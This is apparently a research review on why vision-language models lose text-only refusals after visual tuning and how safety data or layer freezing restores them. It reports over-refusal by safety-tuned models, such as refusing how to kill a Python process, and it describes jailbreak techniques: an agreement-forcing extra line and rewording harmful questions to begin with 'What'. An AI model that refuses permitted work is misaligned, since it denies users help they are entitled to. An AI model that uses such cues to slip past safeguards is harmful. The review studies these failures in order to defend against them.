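Experiments with refusal directions, like the one by Zhang and colleagues, suggest that it is. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, computed such a direction from text prompts in Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B. They then amplified the part of each hidden state that lay along it:

h′ = h + α(h · d)d

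where d is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the strength. When the models had to caption images, this made them refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones at the vast majority of layers. It was sometimes very indiscriminate, and at layer 10 of Gemma 3 it made the model refuse 96.4% of safe images.

The direction couldn't do this if it had disappeared during visual tuning. But D'Incà and colleagues took it from the language model inside each finished VLM, although they describe it as coming from the backbone. As in the test by Zhang and colleagues, the signal could have been stronger before tuning, or a developer could have restored it with later safety training.

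Work on text models also suggests that fine-tuned models keep the ability to refuse. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a single, carefully chosen safety example restored the refusals of fine-tuned models, even after training on large amounts of harmful data. A model that had lost the ability to refuse would presumably need far more than one example to relearn it. The example may have mainly made the models more cautious in general, though. Testing them on harmless requests that look dangerous would help to rule this out.

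A direct test on a VLM would compute the refusal direction in both Vicuna and LLaVA-1.5 from the same text prompts. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) compares the angle and length of refusal directions for different types of input, and both measures would work here. A much shorter or rotated direction in LLaVA-1.5 would support the forgetting explanation. If the direction was nearly the same but harmful prompts no longer shifted the model's activations far enough along it, either the refusals would be outweighed or the model would be failing to recognize the harm.

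*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes writing the original model's refusal direction into the weights of a fine-tuned text model. One could try to repair LLaVA-1.5's refusal signal in the same way, using Vicuna's refusal direction. If this restored LLaVA-1.5's refusals on text, and a random direction of equal length did not, that would be much stronger evidence that a weakened refusal signal caused the loss.

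## Does adding safety examples preserve refusals?

Adding a few thousand safety examples to a VLM's training restores most refusals of plainly worded harmful requests, and can make the VLM safer than the language model it was built on. It does much less for disguised requests, unless the safety training is so heavy that the model also refuses most harmless questions that look dangerous. Nearly all the evidence comes from one dataset, VLGuard, and models trained on it learn partly to react to how a question is worded.

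### What VLGuard contains

VLGuard, which Zong and colleagues describe as the first publicly available safety dataset for VLMs, has 2,000 training images and 1,000 test images. They took the images from five existing collections: personal photographs from Flickr, hateful memes, political memes, deceptive adverts, and pictures of objects such as weapons and cigarettes.

GPT-4 with vision wrote the text after classifying each image as harmful or harmless. For a harmful image, it wrote one instruction about the image and a refusal that explains why. For a harmless image, it wrote an ordinary question with a helpful answer, and a request that OpenAI's usage policy forbids, with a refusal. For a harmless picture of a woman watching a musician, the ordinary question asks what her expression suggests, and the forbidden request asks for personal details about the people in the picture. An advert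 for a home cure for ringing ears counts as harmful, and the answer written for it declines to pass on the medical advice.

Each image therefore comes with exactly one refusal. The harmless images, about half of the total, also add about 1,000 helpful answers, for a total of about 3,000 pairs, two thirds of them refusals. Every pair includes an image, so any improvement on text-only prompts has to carry over from training on images.

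### Two ways to add the examples

Mixed fine-tuning adds VLGuard to the stage-two data and trains on the combined set, with no other change to the training procedure. The safety pairs make up less than half a percent of the mixture, so a batch of 128 samples contains about 0.6 safety pairs on average.

Post-hoc fine-tuning gives the finished VLM a short further round of training. Zong and colleagues combined VLGuard with 5,000 ordinary samples from the VLM's original training data and trained LLaVA-1.5 on the mixture for three passes. With batches of 128, this took about 190 updates, compared with about 5,200 in stage two, and less than an hour on two A100 processors. Safety pairs make up three eighths of the mixture, or about 48 samples per batch, and the model trains on each pair three times instead of once.

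The two versions performed nearly equally on the prompts that Zong and colleagues used, although one might expect the concentrated version to work much better, particularly since no later training can undo it.

### Results on plain requests

The table gives their results for the 7B pair as percentages, scored by refusal phrases. The extra line tells the model to begin with words of agreement. Lower is better in every column.

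| Model | AdvBench, ASR | AdvBench with extra line, ASR | XSTest unsafe prompts, ASR | XSTest safe prompts, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.28 | 69.42 | 9.50 | 26.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 6.45 | 78.27 | 26.50 | 8.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, mixed | 0.19 | 10.58 | 4.00 | 17.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, post-hoc | 0.00 | 13.08 | 6.00 | 19.2 |

Both safety-tuned models refuse nearly everything in plain AdvBench. They are safer than Vicuna on all three sets of harmful prompts, and they refuse fewer of the harmless ones. The safety difference is largest with the extra line, which works on Vicuna 69% of the time but on these models only 11% to 13%. Vicuna, the backbone, lacked most of these refusals, so the safety examples add new refusals as well as preserving the ones it had.

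MiniGPT-v2 improved too. Its ASR on plain AdvBench fell from 19% to zero with mixed training and to 3% with post-hoc training.

A safer model may simply be refusing more prompts of every kind, so d′ is again a useful check. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, d′ rises from 1.98 to 2.68 with mixed training and to 2.43 with post-hoc training. The increase with mixed training is probably too large to be chance, which suggests that VLGuard made the model better at telling the harmful prompts from the safe ones in these tests, as well as more likely to refuse.

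The improvement on XSTest's unsafe prompts is smaller when measured with Llama-Guard. Mixed training lowered the ASR only from 11% to 8%, and post-hoc training lowered it to 4%. Searching for refusal phrases may overstate VLGuard's benefit, because VLGuard teaches a model to write stock refusals. The improvement with the extra line is still large under both scorers. With Llama-Guard, the ASR fell from 81% to 12% after mixed training.

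### How much data, and how far does it carry?

Zong and colleagues varied the number of safety samples from 100 to 2,000 and kept the ordinary data fixed. A small number was enough to stop the model answering plain harmful requests. Adding more mainly helped it refuse harmful requests that included the extra line. The model still answered most of XSTest's safe questions. A hundred or so examples may be enough to restore refusals the model had already learned, while resisting a trick requires more training.

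They also tested whether the safety training carries over to kinds of harm it leaves out. They trained one model on 500 images drawn at random from VLGuard and another on 500 drawn from its non-privacy part, adding 5,000 ordinary samples to each set. The model trained without privacy examples still refused all the privacy-related harmful images in the test set.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same GPT-4 prompt produced the training and test text. A privacy request in VLGuard is probably phrased like the other harmful requests, and a model could refuse it for that reason alone. AdvBench is a better test of whether refusals extend to new subjects. It includes requests about cybercrime, for which VLGuard has no category, and Zong and colleagues wrote none of its prompts. The near-zero ASR on AdvBench suggests that refusals do extend, at least when the request is blunt.

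### Why safety tuning causes over-refusal

VLGuard's training data contains two refusals for every helpful answer. A model trained only on this data can lower its training loss by becoming more likely to open with an apology, whatever the user asks. The easiest behavior to learn is therefore to refuse more often in general.

Zong and colleagues tested the effect of the 5,000 ordinary samples by leaving them out. The model trained on VLGuard alone answered none of XSTest's unsafe questions, but only 41.6% of the safe ones, down from 91.2% before safety training. It refused questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). With the ordinary samples included, the model answered 80.8% of the safe questions and 6% of the unsafe ones.

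The ordinary samples don't have to contain images. Replacing them with 5,000 text instructions from Alpaca gave almost the same result, with 81.1% of the safe questions answered and 8.5% of the unsafe ones. These samples seem to help because they keep training the model to give ordinary answers while it learns to refuse.

Zong and colleagues describe these ablations as LoRA runs, but the 80.8% exactly matches their full fine-tuning result, and their LoRA result elsewhere in the paper is 77.2%. Both figures are far above 41.6%, so the conclusion is the same with either one.

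### Near zero or 45%?

Lee and colleagues used the same dataset and the same two procedures but reached much more pessimistic conclusions. Mixed training lowered the average ASR on text prompts only from 54.4% to 44.8%, still far above the original 10.4% of the backbone, Llama 2-Chat. Post-hoc training lowered it to 0.7%, but the model then refused 73.2% of XSTest's safe questions.

The table compares the two studies. All figures are percentages, and Lee and colleagues' ASR is an average over SORRY-Bench and WildJailbreak.

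| Safety training | Zong: XSTest unsafe, ASR | Zong: XSTest safe, refused | Lee: text ASR | Lee: XSTest safe, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 8.8 | 54.4 | 19.6 |
| Mixed | 4.0 | 17.6 | 44.8 | 21.2 |
| Post-hoc with 5,000 ordinary samples | 6.0 | 19.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Post-hoc, VLGuard alone | 0.0 | 58.4 | 0.7 | 73.2 |

The last row assumes that Lee and colleagues used no ordinary samples in their post-hoc run. This assumption is fairly safe because they mention only further fine-tuning with VLGuard, and their model over-refused heavily, as Zong and colleagues' did when trained on VLGuard alone. Lee and colleagues also don't give the number of passes over the data. The safety run took about an hour on four H100 processors, compared with about six hours for all of the visual training. That seems long for 3,000 examples, so the model may have gone through them many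 times, though part of the hour could be overhead.

On this reading, the two studies don't disagree about post-hoc training. A model that refuses 73.2% of harmless questions will have a very low attack success rate (ASR) on almost any set of harmful ones, so the 0.7% ASR isn't evidence that the model has regained the ability to tell harmful questions from harmless ones. Post-hoc training also doesn't have to make a model refuse so many harmless questions.

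The gap between the mixed runs needs a different explanation. Lee and colleagues repeated their mixed run with Vicuna 7B, the backbone that Zong and colleagues used, and the average ASR on text fell only from 58.7% to 51.1%. With much the same model, recipe and safety data, the ASR was 0.2% on plain AdvBench in Zong and colleagues' study and 51% on disguised requests in Lee and colleagues' study.

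The training itself seems to have worked equally well in both studies. FigStep is a set of harmful instructions drawn as text inside images, and both teams' mixed models answered none of them. In the Llama 2-Chat version, the average attack success rate on prompts with images fell from 96.2% to 3.1%. Because the training worked so well on images, a mistake in the set-up is unlikely to explain its failure on text.

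Prompt difficulty explains most of the gap, since the same safety examples helped less on harder prompts. In the study by Lee and colleagues, mixed training recovered about half of the text-only loss on SORRY-Bench, lowering the attack success rate (ASR) from 26.2% to 15.8%, compared with 6.5% for the backbone. On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, it recovered about a fifth, lowering the ASR from 58.1% to 48.6%, compared with 10.9% for the backbone.

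This is unsurprising given what VLGuard contains. Its harmful instructions average roughly 8 to 14 words and are explicit. Nothing in the dataset resembles a harmful request inside a long role-play. The extra line that Zong and colleagues used is also a trick, but it leaves the blunt request at the start of the prompt, where a model that has learned to refuse such requests can still recognise it.

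The mixed model answered 16% of SORRY-Bench's requests harmfully even though they are plainly worded, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Many of SORRY-Bench's topics are probably less blatantly harmful than AdvBench's, and the two studies scored replies differently. Either difference could account for the 16 points.

The untested cells in the table matter most to a developer. Post-hoc training with ordinary samples gave a good balance on XSTest, but neither study tested it on disguised requests. If it kept the ASR on WildJailbreak low without much over-refusal, it would almost fully remedy the text-only loss. If the ASR stayed near 45%, the low figure in the study by Lee and colleagues would be almost entirely due to indiscriminate refusal.

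### A collapse on one benchmark

Lee and colleagues also report that post-hoc training cut the VLM's average score on image understanding from 64.3% to 42.3%. They suggest that the model may have lost what it learned in visual tuning, but the separate scores support a different explanation.

| Benchmark | Before | After post-hoc training |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 65.3 | 60.1 |
| SEEDBench | 67.1 | 64.3 |
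| MME | 61.2 | 2.01 |

MME accounts for 88% of the total fall. Without it, the average goes from 66.2% to 62.2%, a loss of 4 points.

Each MME question has two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%, and a loss of knowledge about images can't explain a score of 2%. Lee and colleagues marked answers by exact match, which would count a refusal as wrong and might do the same to a full sentence where the benchmark expected one word. VLGuard's helpful answers average 37 words and its refusals are mostly longer, so a model trained only on VLGuard could easily stop giving one-word replies. MMBench and SEEDBench have four options per question, and for some reason the model kept to their format much better.

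Zong and colleagues' results support this. Their model trained on VLGuard alone averaged 61.6% on two image benchmarks, ScienceQA and VizWiz, up from 61.4% before that training. With ordinary samples added to VLGuard, the average was 62.8%. They also had three people compare replies to 30 harmless image prompts from models before and after post-hoc training, without telling them which model wrote which. The judges preferred LLaVA-1.5 7B's new replies 55% of the time, so they saw no real loss of quality.

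None of these tests is MME, so they don't prove that the format caused the collapse. Reading a few dozen of the model's MME answers would show whether it did. The Vicuna version probably had the same problem, since its average fell from 61.1% to 39.9%, about as much as a collapse on one of three benchmarks would cause.

### Text-only safety data

Safety examples may not need images if the aim is only to restore refusals on text prompts. Zong and colleagues tested this with a text-only safety dataset that Bianchi and colleagues had built for Llama models. Zong's team trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on that dataset and 5,000 ordinary LLaVA samples, as in their post-hoc runs. The table gives the ASR in percent.

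| Safety data | AdvBench | AdvBench with extra line | VLGuard, harmful request about a harmless image | VLGuard, harmful image | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.45 | 78.27 | 87.46 | 72.62 | 90.40 |
| Text only | 0.00 | 8.90 | 85.13 | 56.57 | 87.00 |
| VLGuard | 0.00 | 13.08 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.00 |

Training on VLGuard, which includes images, helped preserve refusals on AdvBench's text prompts. The text data did as well or slightly better on AdvBench, but it helped very little on prompts with images.

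This fits the view that the text-only loss and the image effect are separate failures. The 85% in the middle column probably combines an image effect with unfamiliar subject matter, even though the harm there is in the text and the image is harmless. Many of those requests only make sense with the picture, such as asking who a pictured person is, and a text-only dataset may contain nothing like them.

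Zong and colleagues are right to conclude that text-only data are insufficient for a VLM that has to handle images, but image data may not be sufficient for text. The mixed run by Lee and colleagues had the opposite imbalance, with 3% on images and 45% on text. A developer could train on both kinds of data and include disguised text requests paired with refusals, but neither study tried this.

### Does the model learn the harm or the wording?

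A model can reduce its loss on VLGuard without recognising harm if a superficial feature of the questions predicts which ones get refusals. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that the first word is such a feature. More than 80% of VLGuard's safe questions use "what", presumably because GPT-4 tends to phrase questions about pictures that way. The questions that begin with "share" are all unsafe.

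To test whether models rely on this, they rewrote harmful questions to begin with "What" and harmless ones to begin with "Share", without changing their meaning. The questions, all paired with images, came from VLGuard's test set and SPA-VL, a separate safety dataset. Each harmful question got three rewrites, and the attack counted as a success if any of them drew an unsafe reply, as judged by another VLM. Each harmless question got one rewrite. The table shows percentages for LLaVA-1.5 7B with full fine-tuning, with results for the original questions before each arrow and for the rewritten ones after it.

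| Model | VLGuard, harmful answered | SPA-VL, harmful answered | VLGuard, harmless refused | SPA-VL, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning | 64.3 → 90.3 | 46.4 → 52.1 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 14.7 → 9.8 |
| Mixed | 0.2 → 55.0 | 14.3 → 37.7 | 4.5 → 91.8 | 68.7 → 98.9 |
| Post-hoc | 0.2 → 46.8 | 13.6 → 33.0 | 2.7 → 90.8 | 60.4 → 100.0 |

The mixed model had a near-perfect record on VLGuard, but when the harmful questions were reworded to begin with "What", the attack success rate (ASR) rose to 55%. Rewrites that didn't begin with "What" remained ineffective, so rewording alone doesn't explain the increase. When Chen and colleagues hid the word "What" in harmful questions, the mixed model was more likely to refuse. When they hid "Share" in harmless questions, it was less likely to refuse.

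"Mirage" overstates the first half of this result. With one rewrite, safety training still prevented most of the harmful replies, even though the attacker knew the cue. The mixed model's ASR was 25%, compared with 74% for the untuned model. Three attempts help an attacker against any model, and the same attack raised the untuned model's ASR to 90%.

The mixed model's refusals of harmless questions are harder to excuse. A single rewrite raised its refusal rate on VLGuard's harmless questions from 4.5% to 92%, while the untuned model's rate didn't change. Even without rewriting, the mixed model refused 69% of SPA-VL's harmless questions, compared with 15% for the untuned model. The same kind of model had refused under 18% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which has no images, so the over-refusal that VLGuard causes is probably much worse on image prompts than the results of Zong and colleagues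 suggest.

First words might also explain VLGuard's success on text prompts. AdvBench contains only commands, so a model that had only learned to answer "what" questions and refuse commands would score very well on it. WildJailbreak's disguised requests would give such a model fewer familiar cues, and mixed training helped least there. Rewriting AdvBench's commands as "what" questions, with no image, would test this explanation directly, but Chen and colleagues worked only with image prompts.

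The XSTest results suggest that the cue doesn't explain everything. Many of XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts have the same wording up to the word that makes one of them harmful, as with shooting a photo and shooting a person. A rule based on the first word couldn't tell these apart, yet d′ rose after safety training. Most likely, models learn to recognise some harm and also pick up habits from GPT-4's phrasing.

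Chen and colleagues propose unlearning, which trains the model not to give harmful replies without showing it example refusals. Another approach is to keep the refusals and write better training examples.

### Newer data recipes

In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed refusals from the safety data altogether. They asked GPT-4o-mini to turn the abstracts of AI safety papers into descriptions of ominous scenes, with details such as warning signs and surveillance cameras, and used an image generator to make 700 pictures from them. They then wrote 4,200 neutral questions and answers about the pictures, such as what the image shows or what the place is for. An automatic check rejected questions that used words like "danger" or "threat". They hypothesized that training on threatening scenes makes a model more vigilant, even without instructions to refuse.

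Yang and colleagues compared this with VLGuard on four VLMs. The table gives the results for two of them, in percent. The ASR is an average over FigStep, SPA-VL and MM-SafetyBench, which pairs harmful questions with related images. The refusal rate is for MM-Vet, a set of ordinary questions about pictures.

| Model | Training | Average ASR | Ordinary questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | None | 68.7 | not given |
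| | VLGuard | 24.0 | 12.7 |
| | Ominous images | 23.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | None | 38.8 | not given |
| | VLGuard | 14.4 | 9.0 |
| | Ominous images | 14.2 | 2.6 |

VLGuard and the ominous images have practically the same average attack success rate (ASR). VLGuard did better on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, and the ominous images did better on SPA-VL. The two methods differ much more in unnecessary refusals, which were less frequent with the ominous images.

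This is surprising, since Qi and colleagues found that ordinary harmless tuning makes models less safe. The main experiments don't include the obvious control, which is to train on the same neutral questions with cheerful or dull pictures. Something other than the threat in the images could therefore be responsible, such as the style of GPT-4o-mini's answers. The VLGuard baseline also looks weak. Its ASR on FigStep for LLaVA-1.5 7B is 8.8%, while Zong and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both got it to zero, though with different scorers. MM-Vet's questions don't look dangerous, so the low refusal rates don't show much about how the model would do on a test like XSTest.

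All three of these safety benchmarks use images, so they don't measure whether safety examples preserve refusals of text-only requests. Yang and colleagues trained a version of each model on text-only safety data, and it resisted image attacks less well than the version trained on images. That agrees with Zong and colleagues' finding, but this test also used images.

Other recent recipes keep explicit safety labels but try to avoid teaching models bad habits. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) uses pairs of contrasting images, which should make it harder for a model to decide from the wording alone. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists both VLGuard and its 2025 successor, Robust-VLGuard, which includes images that don't match their text and is meant to protect models against noisy images as well as jailbreaks.

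Over-refusal remains a serious problem with VLGuard on newer models. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a result from Rong and colleagues for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers. It refused 21% of the harmless prompts in MOSSBench, an over-refusal test with images, before safety tuning and 95% after tuning on VLGuard. Tuning on another dataset, Think-in-Safety, brought the figure to 64%. The non-thinking Qwen3-VL that Yang and colleagues tuned on VLGuard refused only 9% of the prompts in MM-Vet. The models and training runs differ, but the prompts probably explain much of the gap, because a model that has learned to refuse on superficial grounds will mostly refuse questions that look suspicious.

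The training recipe in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* kept over-refusal at or below 5.3% on prompts like those used in training. In its safety tests, the model answers questions about an image or points to things in it. *ContraSafe-VL* also measures safety on unsafe prompts that combine text and images. Neither paper, nor the work by Yang and colleagues, reports its main safety results on harmful prompts without an image. On tests with images, the mixed model that Lee and colleagues trained would have looked almost fully repaired, with an ASR of 3%, but it still gave harmful replies to nearly half of WildJailbreak's text prompts.

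## Does freezing the language model keep its refusals?

Freezing the whole language model keeps its refusals on prompts without an image, as long as training adds nothing else that acts on text, because the VLM then answers text exactly as its backbone does. Freezing only the middle layers is much less effective, and recovered roughly a quarter to a third of the loss in refusals in the one study that tried it. Neither method does much to preserve refusals when a harmful request comes with an image. Full freezing also tends to make a VLM worse at understanding images, unless its developers add many new weights to process them.

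### The argument from construction

A language model turns a text into probabilities for the next token. If a VLM's language model has the same weights θ as its backbone and receives the same text, then

p_VLM(next token | text; θ) = p_backbone(next token | text; θ)

at every step. The two models write the same replies and have the same ASR on any set of text prompts. This covers disguised requests and even optimised attacks.

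All of the text has to match, including the system prompt and the chat template (the fixed markers around each message). A frozen VLM with a new system prompt could refuse much less than its backbone, as Llama 2-Chat refused less once Röttger and colleagues removed its system prompt. The sampling settings also have to match, and any module that training adds must have no effect when there is no image.

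Freezing can also preserve only the refusals the language model already has. Vicuna 7B complies with most AdvBench requests that include a line asking for agreement, and a VLM built on a frozen Vicuna 7B would do the same.

An earlier result from Xu and colleagues provides a check on this argument. InstructBLIP's training changed only the network between the vision encoder and the language model, so the model should avoid toxic replies to written captions exactly as often as Vicuna does. InstructBLIP avoided them 22.8% of the time and Vicuna 23.5%. Since the language model's weights didn't change, the 0.7-point gap probably comes from a different template, a different version of Vicuna or random sampling. The other two VLMs in that test lost 0.8 and 1.3 points, which is hard to distinguish from this kind of noise.

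### Frozen weights don't always mean a frozen model

With LoRA, a layer with weight matrix W no longer turns an input vector x into Wx, but into

Wx + BAx

The second term, from the small trained matrices B and A, is usually nonzero, whether x comes from an image or a word. LLaVA-1.5 could therefore lose refusals under LoRA, and in tests by Zong and colleagues it lost more than under full fine-tuning.

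Adapters can have the same effect without changing any of the model's existing matrices. *LLaMA-Adapter V2* (2023) builds on a method that freezes all of LLaMA and trains a short sequence of vectors, placed before the word tokens in the higher layers. A gate that starts at zero controls the vectors' influence, so the model begins identical to LLaMA and diverges from it as the gate opens. The added module has only 1.2 million weights, but it is meant to teach LLaMA to follow instructions, including text-only ones, so the model's behaviour on text has to change.

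Added weights cannot weaken a model's refusals of text-only prompts if they act only on image tokens. Partial LoRA meets this condition by computing Wx + BAx for image tokens and plain Wx for text tokens. *Exploiting Mixture-of-Experts Redundancy Unlocks Multimodal Generative Abilities* (2025) applies it to a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. However, training also updates the router and the experts, which process text tokens too, so the model's refusals of text-only prompts could still weaken even though the adapters act only on image tokens.

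Microsoft makes a stronger claim for Phi-4-Multimodal. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) says that the language model stays entirely frozen, that only LoRA modules are added, and that performance on pure text is unchanged. Ordinary LoRA modules would also change how the model responds to text, so the claim must depend on switching them off when the prompt has no image. The model then handles text-only prompts as it did before, but attaching any image switches on weights that were not part of the backbone's safety training.

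### Designs that leave text alone

Developers first froze language models to save computation and keep general abilities, with little concern for refusals. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) describes an early example, Frozen (2021). Its developers trained a vision encoder and a linear mapping from scratch, kept a 7-billion-weight language model frozen, and got modest results. DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) added cross-attention layers between the layers of a frozen language model so that text tokens could read information from an image. BLIP-2 (2023) froze both the vision encoder and the language model and trained a small network between them. The language models in these systems had little or no safety training to preserve.

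Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *CogVLM*, started from Vicuna v1.5 7B, the backbone of LLaVA-1.5. They gave every layer a second set of attention and feed-forward weights, called the visual expert, which begins as a copy of Vicuna's own. Image tokens go through the expert and text tokens through the original weights. For the attention queries, for example,

Q = concat(X_I W_I, X_T W_T)

where X_I and X_T are the hidden states of the image and text tokens, W_I belongs to the expert and W_T to Vicuna. Without an image, X_I is empty and Q is just X_T W_T, exactly what Vicuna computes. The keys, the values and the feed-forward part work the same way. The expert doubles the number of weights in the language model, but each token uses only one of the two sets, so the amount of computation per token stays the same.

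Wang and colleagues conclude that CogVLM behaves like the original language model when the input has no image, but they don't test refusals. It's also not certain that the language model stayed frozen in the finished chat model. They say that during instruction tuning they trained the vision encoder at a tenth of the learning rate of the "remaining training parameters", but they don't list those parameters. Zong and colleagues count CogVLM among the VLMs whose training fine-tunes the language model. The weights of both CogVLM and Vicuna are public, so comparing them could settle the question.

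*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes each stage of training Meta's image adapters more clearly. The team inserted a cross-attention layer after every fourth layer of the text model. They trained these layers and the vision encoder on about 6 billion image-text pairs, with the pre-trained text model frozen. Before instruction tuning, they replaced the text model's weights with those of the instruction-tuned version and froze these too, "to maintain text-only performance". The later preference training again updated only the vision side. The instruction-tuned weights that produce Llama 3's refusals therefore remain unchanged in the VLM.

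With no image, the cross-attention layers have no image features to attend to, so the text model should run as it did before they were added. Meta reports these models' scores on image and video benchmarks but doesn't compare their refusals with the original text models' on the same prompts. Such a comparison would mainly catch implementation mistakes, such as a changed system prompt.

### What does freezing cost?

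Wang and colleagues trained versions of CogVLM for 6,000 steps each, varying which weights they updated. The caption score measures how closely the model's captions match human ones, and the other columns give accuracy in percent on questions about images.

| What training updates | Weights trained | COCO captions | OKVQA | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projector only | 140M | 131.2 | 55.1 | 40.7 | 73.8 |
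| Projector and language model | 6.9B | 140.3 | 56.8 | 44.7 | 78.9 |
| Visual expert in every fourth layer | 1.7B | 138.7 | 58.9 | 44.1 | 77.6 |
| Visual expert in every layer | 6.6B | 142.8 | 59.3 | 45.3 | 80.0 |

Training only the projector lowers scores by about 2 to 5 points on the questions and 9 on the captions, compared with training the language model too. The full visual expert, with about the same number of trained weights as the trained language model, did better on all four tests. Most of the loss from freezing therefore seems to come from having too few trainable weights for learning about images, and a developer who can run a larger model may be able to avoid it.

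Other teams also found that simply freezing the language model hurts performance. In *VILA* (2023), a model whose language model was frozen during pre-training on images did decently on tasks without worked examples but was poor at learning from examples in its prompt. Google's team tried freezing different combinations of parts in *PaliGemma* (2024), a VLM with 3 billion weights, and every combination that included the language model performed significantly worse.

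Both results are about freezing during pre-training, which doesn't protect refusals if a later stage trains the language model. VILA's instruction tuning evidently trained it, because the team had to add text-only instructions at that stage to repair a decline on text tasks. LLaVA-1.5 freezes the language model in its first stage but trains it later, so that freezing doesn't protect refusals either.

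More recent designs suggest that freezing the language model can sacrifice little image performance. Microsoft claims in the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* that its LoRA modules lose very little on image benchmarks compared with full fine-tuning, and that cross-attention designs often lose more. Meta's largest Llama 3 vision model, which uses cross-attention, still scored 64.5% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, compared with 56.4% for GPT-4V and 69.1% for GPT-4o. A system with a frozen text model could therefore be competitive in 2024. But Meta gives no matching run with a trained text model, and its adapters are very large, with about 100 billion weights for a text model of 405 billion.

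The choice of training data can matter more than freezing. Tu and colleagues asked VLMs about unusual images, such as objects in odd poses or bad weather. InstructBLIP scored 75% and MiniGPT-4 scored 42%, although both were built on a frozen Vicuna v0 7B. The fully tuned LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 70%. Tu and colleagues attribute the gap between the two frozen models to data, since InstructBLIP trained on 13 datasets and MiniGPT-4's instruction tuning used only 3,500 samples. But in figures that Wang and colleagues collected, InstructBLIP scored 34% on MMBench, compared with 64% for LLaVA-1.5, although the two were level on SEED-Bench.

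Leaving the language model unfrozen can also damage abilities unrelated to safety. When Wang and colleagues trained the language model directly on image captions, its MMLU score fell to 24.9% within 2,500 steps, which is no better than guessing on four-option questions. Captions are much less varied than LLaVA's instruction data, which lowered LLaVA-1.5 7B's MMLU score by only 12 points.

### Freezing only the safety layers

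A compromise is to freeze only the layers that matter most for refusing. Lee and colleagues froze layers 6 to 14 of Llama 2-Chat 7B, which earlier work had identified as its safety layers, and trained the rest on the usual data with the usual loss. In separate runs, they also froze the layers before or after these.

| Frozen layers | ASR, text | ASR, images | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Image understanding |
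|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 97.3 | 25.1 | 64.3 |
| 0 to 5 | 65.3 | 98.4 | 21.3 | 65.1 |
| 6 to 14 | 41.3 | 91.5 | 27.4 | 65.2 |
| 15 to 31 | 61.6 | 97.9 | 26.1 | 48.3 |

Freezing the safety layers lowered the ASR on text by 17.3 points compared with the first row. The drop would be 13.1 points if measured from the 54.4% listed for the fully tuned model in the paper's main results. The first row may contain a mistake, because its three safety figures nearly match those for the VLM built on Vicuna (58.7, 97.3 and 25.3), while its image understanding score is the one reported for Llama 2-Chat's VLM.

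The backbone's own ASR was 10.4%, so freezing recovered 36% of the loss in safety measured against the first baseline and 30% measured against the second. With Vicuna, freezing lowered the ASR from 58.7% to 47.6%, recovering about 24% of the loss. Freezing therefore seems to help, but most of the loss remains.

Freezing either of the other two blocks left the model less safe than full fine-tuning by both baselines, perhaps because training then had to change the middle layers more to reach the same loss. One of those blocks, layers 15 to 31, makes up more than half of the model, so the benefit doesn't come simply from training fewer weights. These appear to be single runs, though, and the blocks differ in size. Freezing a different set of nine layers, such as 15 to 23, would be a fairer comparison.

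Partial freezing lacks the guarantee that full freezing provides. Lee and colleagues confirmed that the weights of the safety layers (6 to 14) had not changed, but a frozen layer still gives a different output when its input differs. Training changed layers 0 to 5, so layer 6 receives altered input even for plain text, and the trained layers above 14 can override the safety layers' output.

Freezing layers 0 to 14 together would remove the first of these problems. The text-only states would then match Llama 2-Chat's exactly up to layer 14, so any remaining loss of safety would come from the layers above. This might do little harm to image understanding, since freezing either block alone left it at about 65%. Lee and colleagues don't report such a run.

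With the top layers frozen, the score drops to 48.3%, which they attribute to the model failing to learn high-level representations of images. That could be right, but a collapse on MME alone, like the one after their post-hoc training on VLGuard, would also explain most of the drop.

It also isn't clear whether the frozen model became better at picking out harmful requests or just more cautious. The logistic measure from earlier, in which m is the tendency to refuse minus the tendency to answer, gives a rough answer that depends on which baseline is correct. With the main results as the baseline, m rose by 0.53 on harmful prompts and 0.44 on safe ones, so general caution could explain most of the gain. With the first row of the table as the baseline, m rose by 0.70 on harmful prompts and 0.12 on safe ones, so the gain looks mostly selective. For Vicuna, the rises were 0.45 and 0.22, respectively.

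### Why can a frozen model still fail on images?

Once there is an image, the input is no longer the same as the backbone's, and the argument from construction stops applying. In an attention layer, each token takes a weighted average over the tokens before it. Let S_T be the total weight on text tokens before scaling and S_I the total on image tokens. In the first layer, the output for a word that follows an image is

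o = (S_T · o_T + S_I · o_I) / (S_T + S_I)

where o_T is the output the text alone would have produced and o_I is the average over the image tokens. Suppose the text tokens have a total weight of 10, and each of 576 image tokens has a weight of 0.05. Then S_I is 28.8 and the text supplies only 26% of the output. The later layers, including those that matter for refusing, receive states unlike the ones in their safety training even though every weight is the same. This is the shift that Liu and colleagues describe. In Llama 3's design, separate layers add the image's contribution, but they also change the text tokens' states.

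Training on the image side could make refusals even less likely. Wang and colleagues compare the image vectors in simple designs with a frozen language model to the learned prefix in P-tuning, which steers a frozen model by training a few vectors placed before the prompt. In visual instruction tuning, nearly every image comes with a request and a helpful answer. The projector could therefore learn vectors that describe the picture and also make an answer more likely than a refusal, though nobody seems to have tested this.

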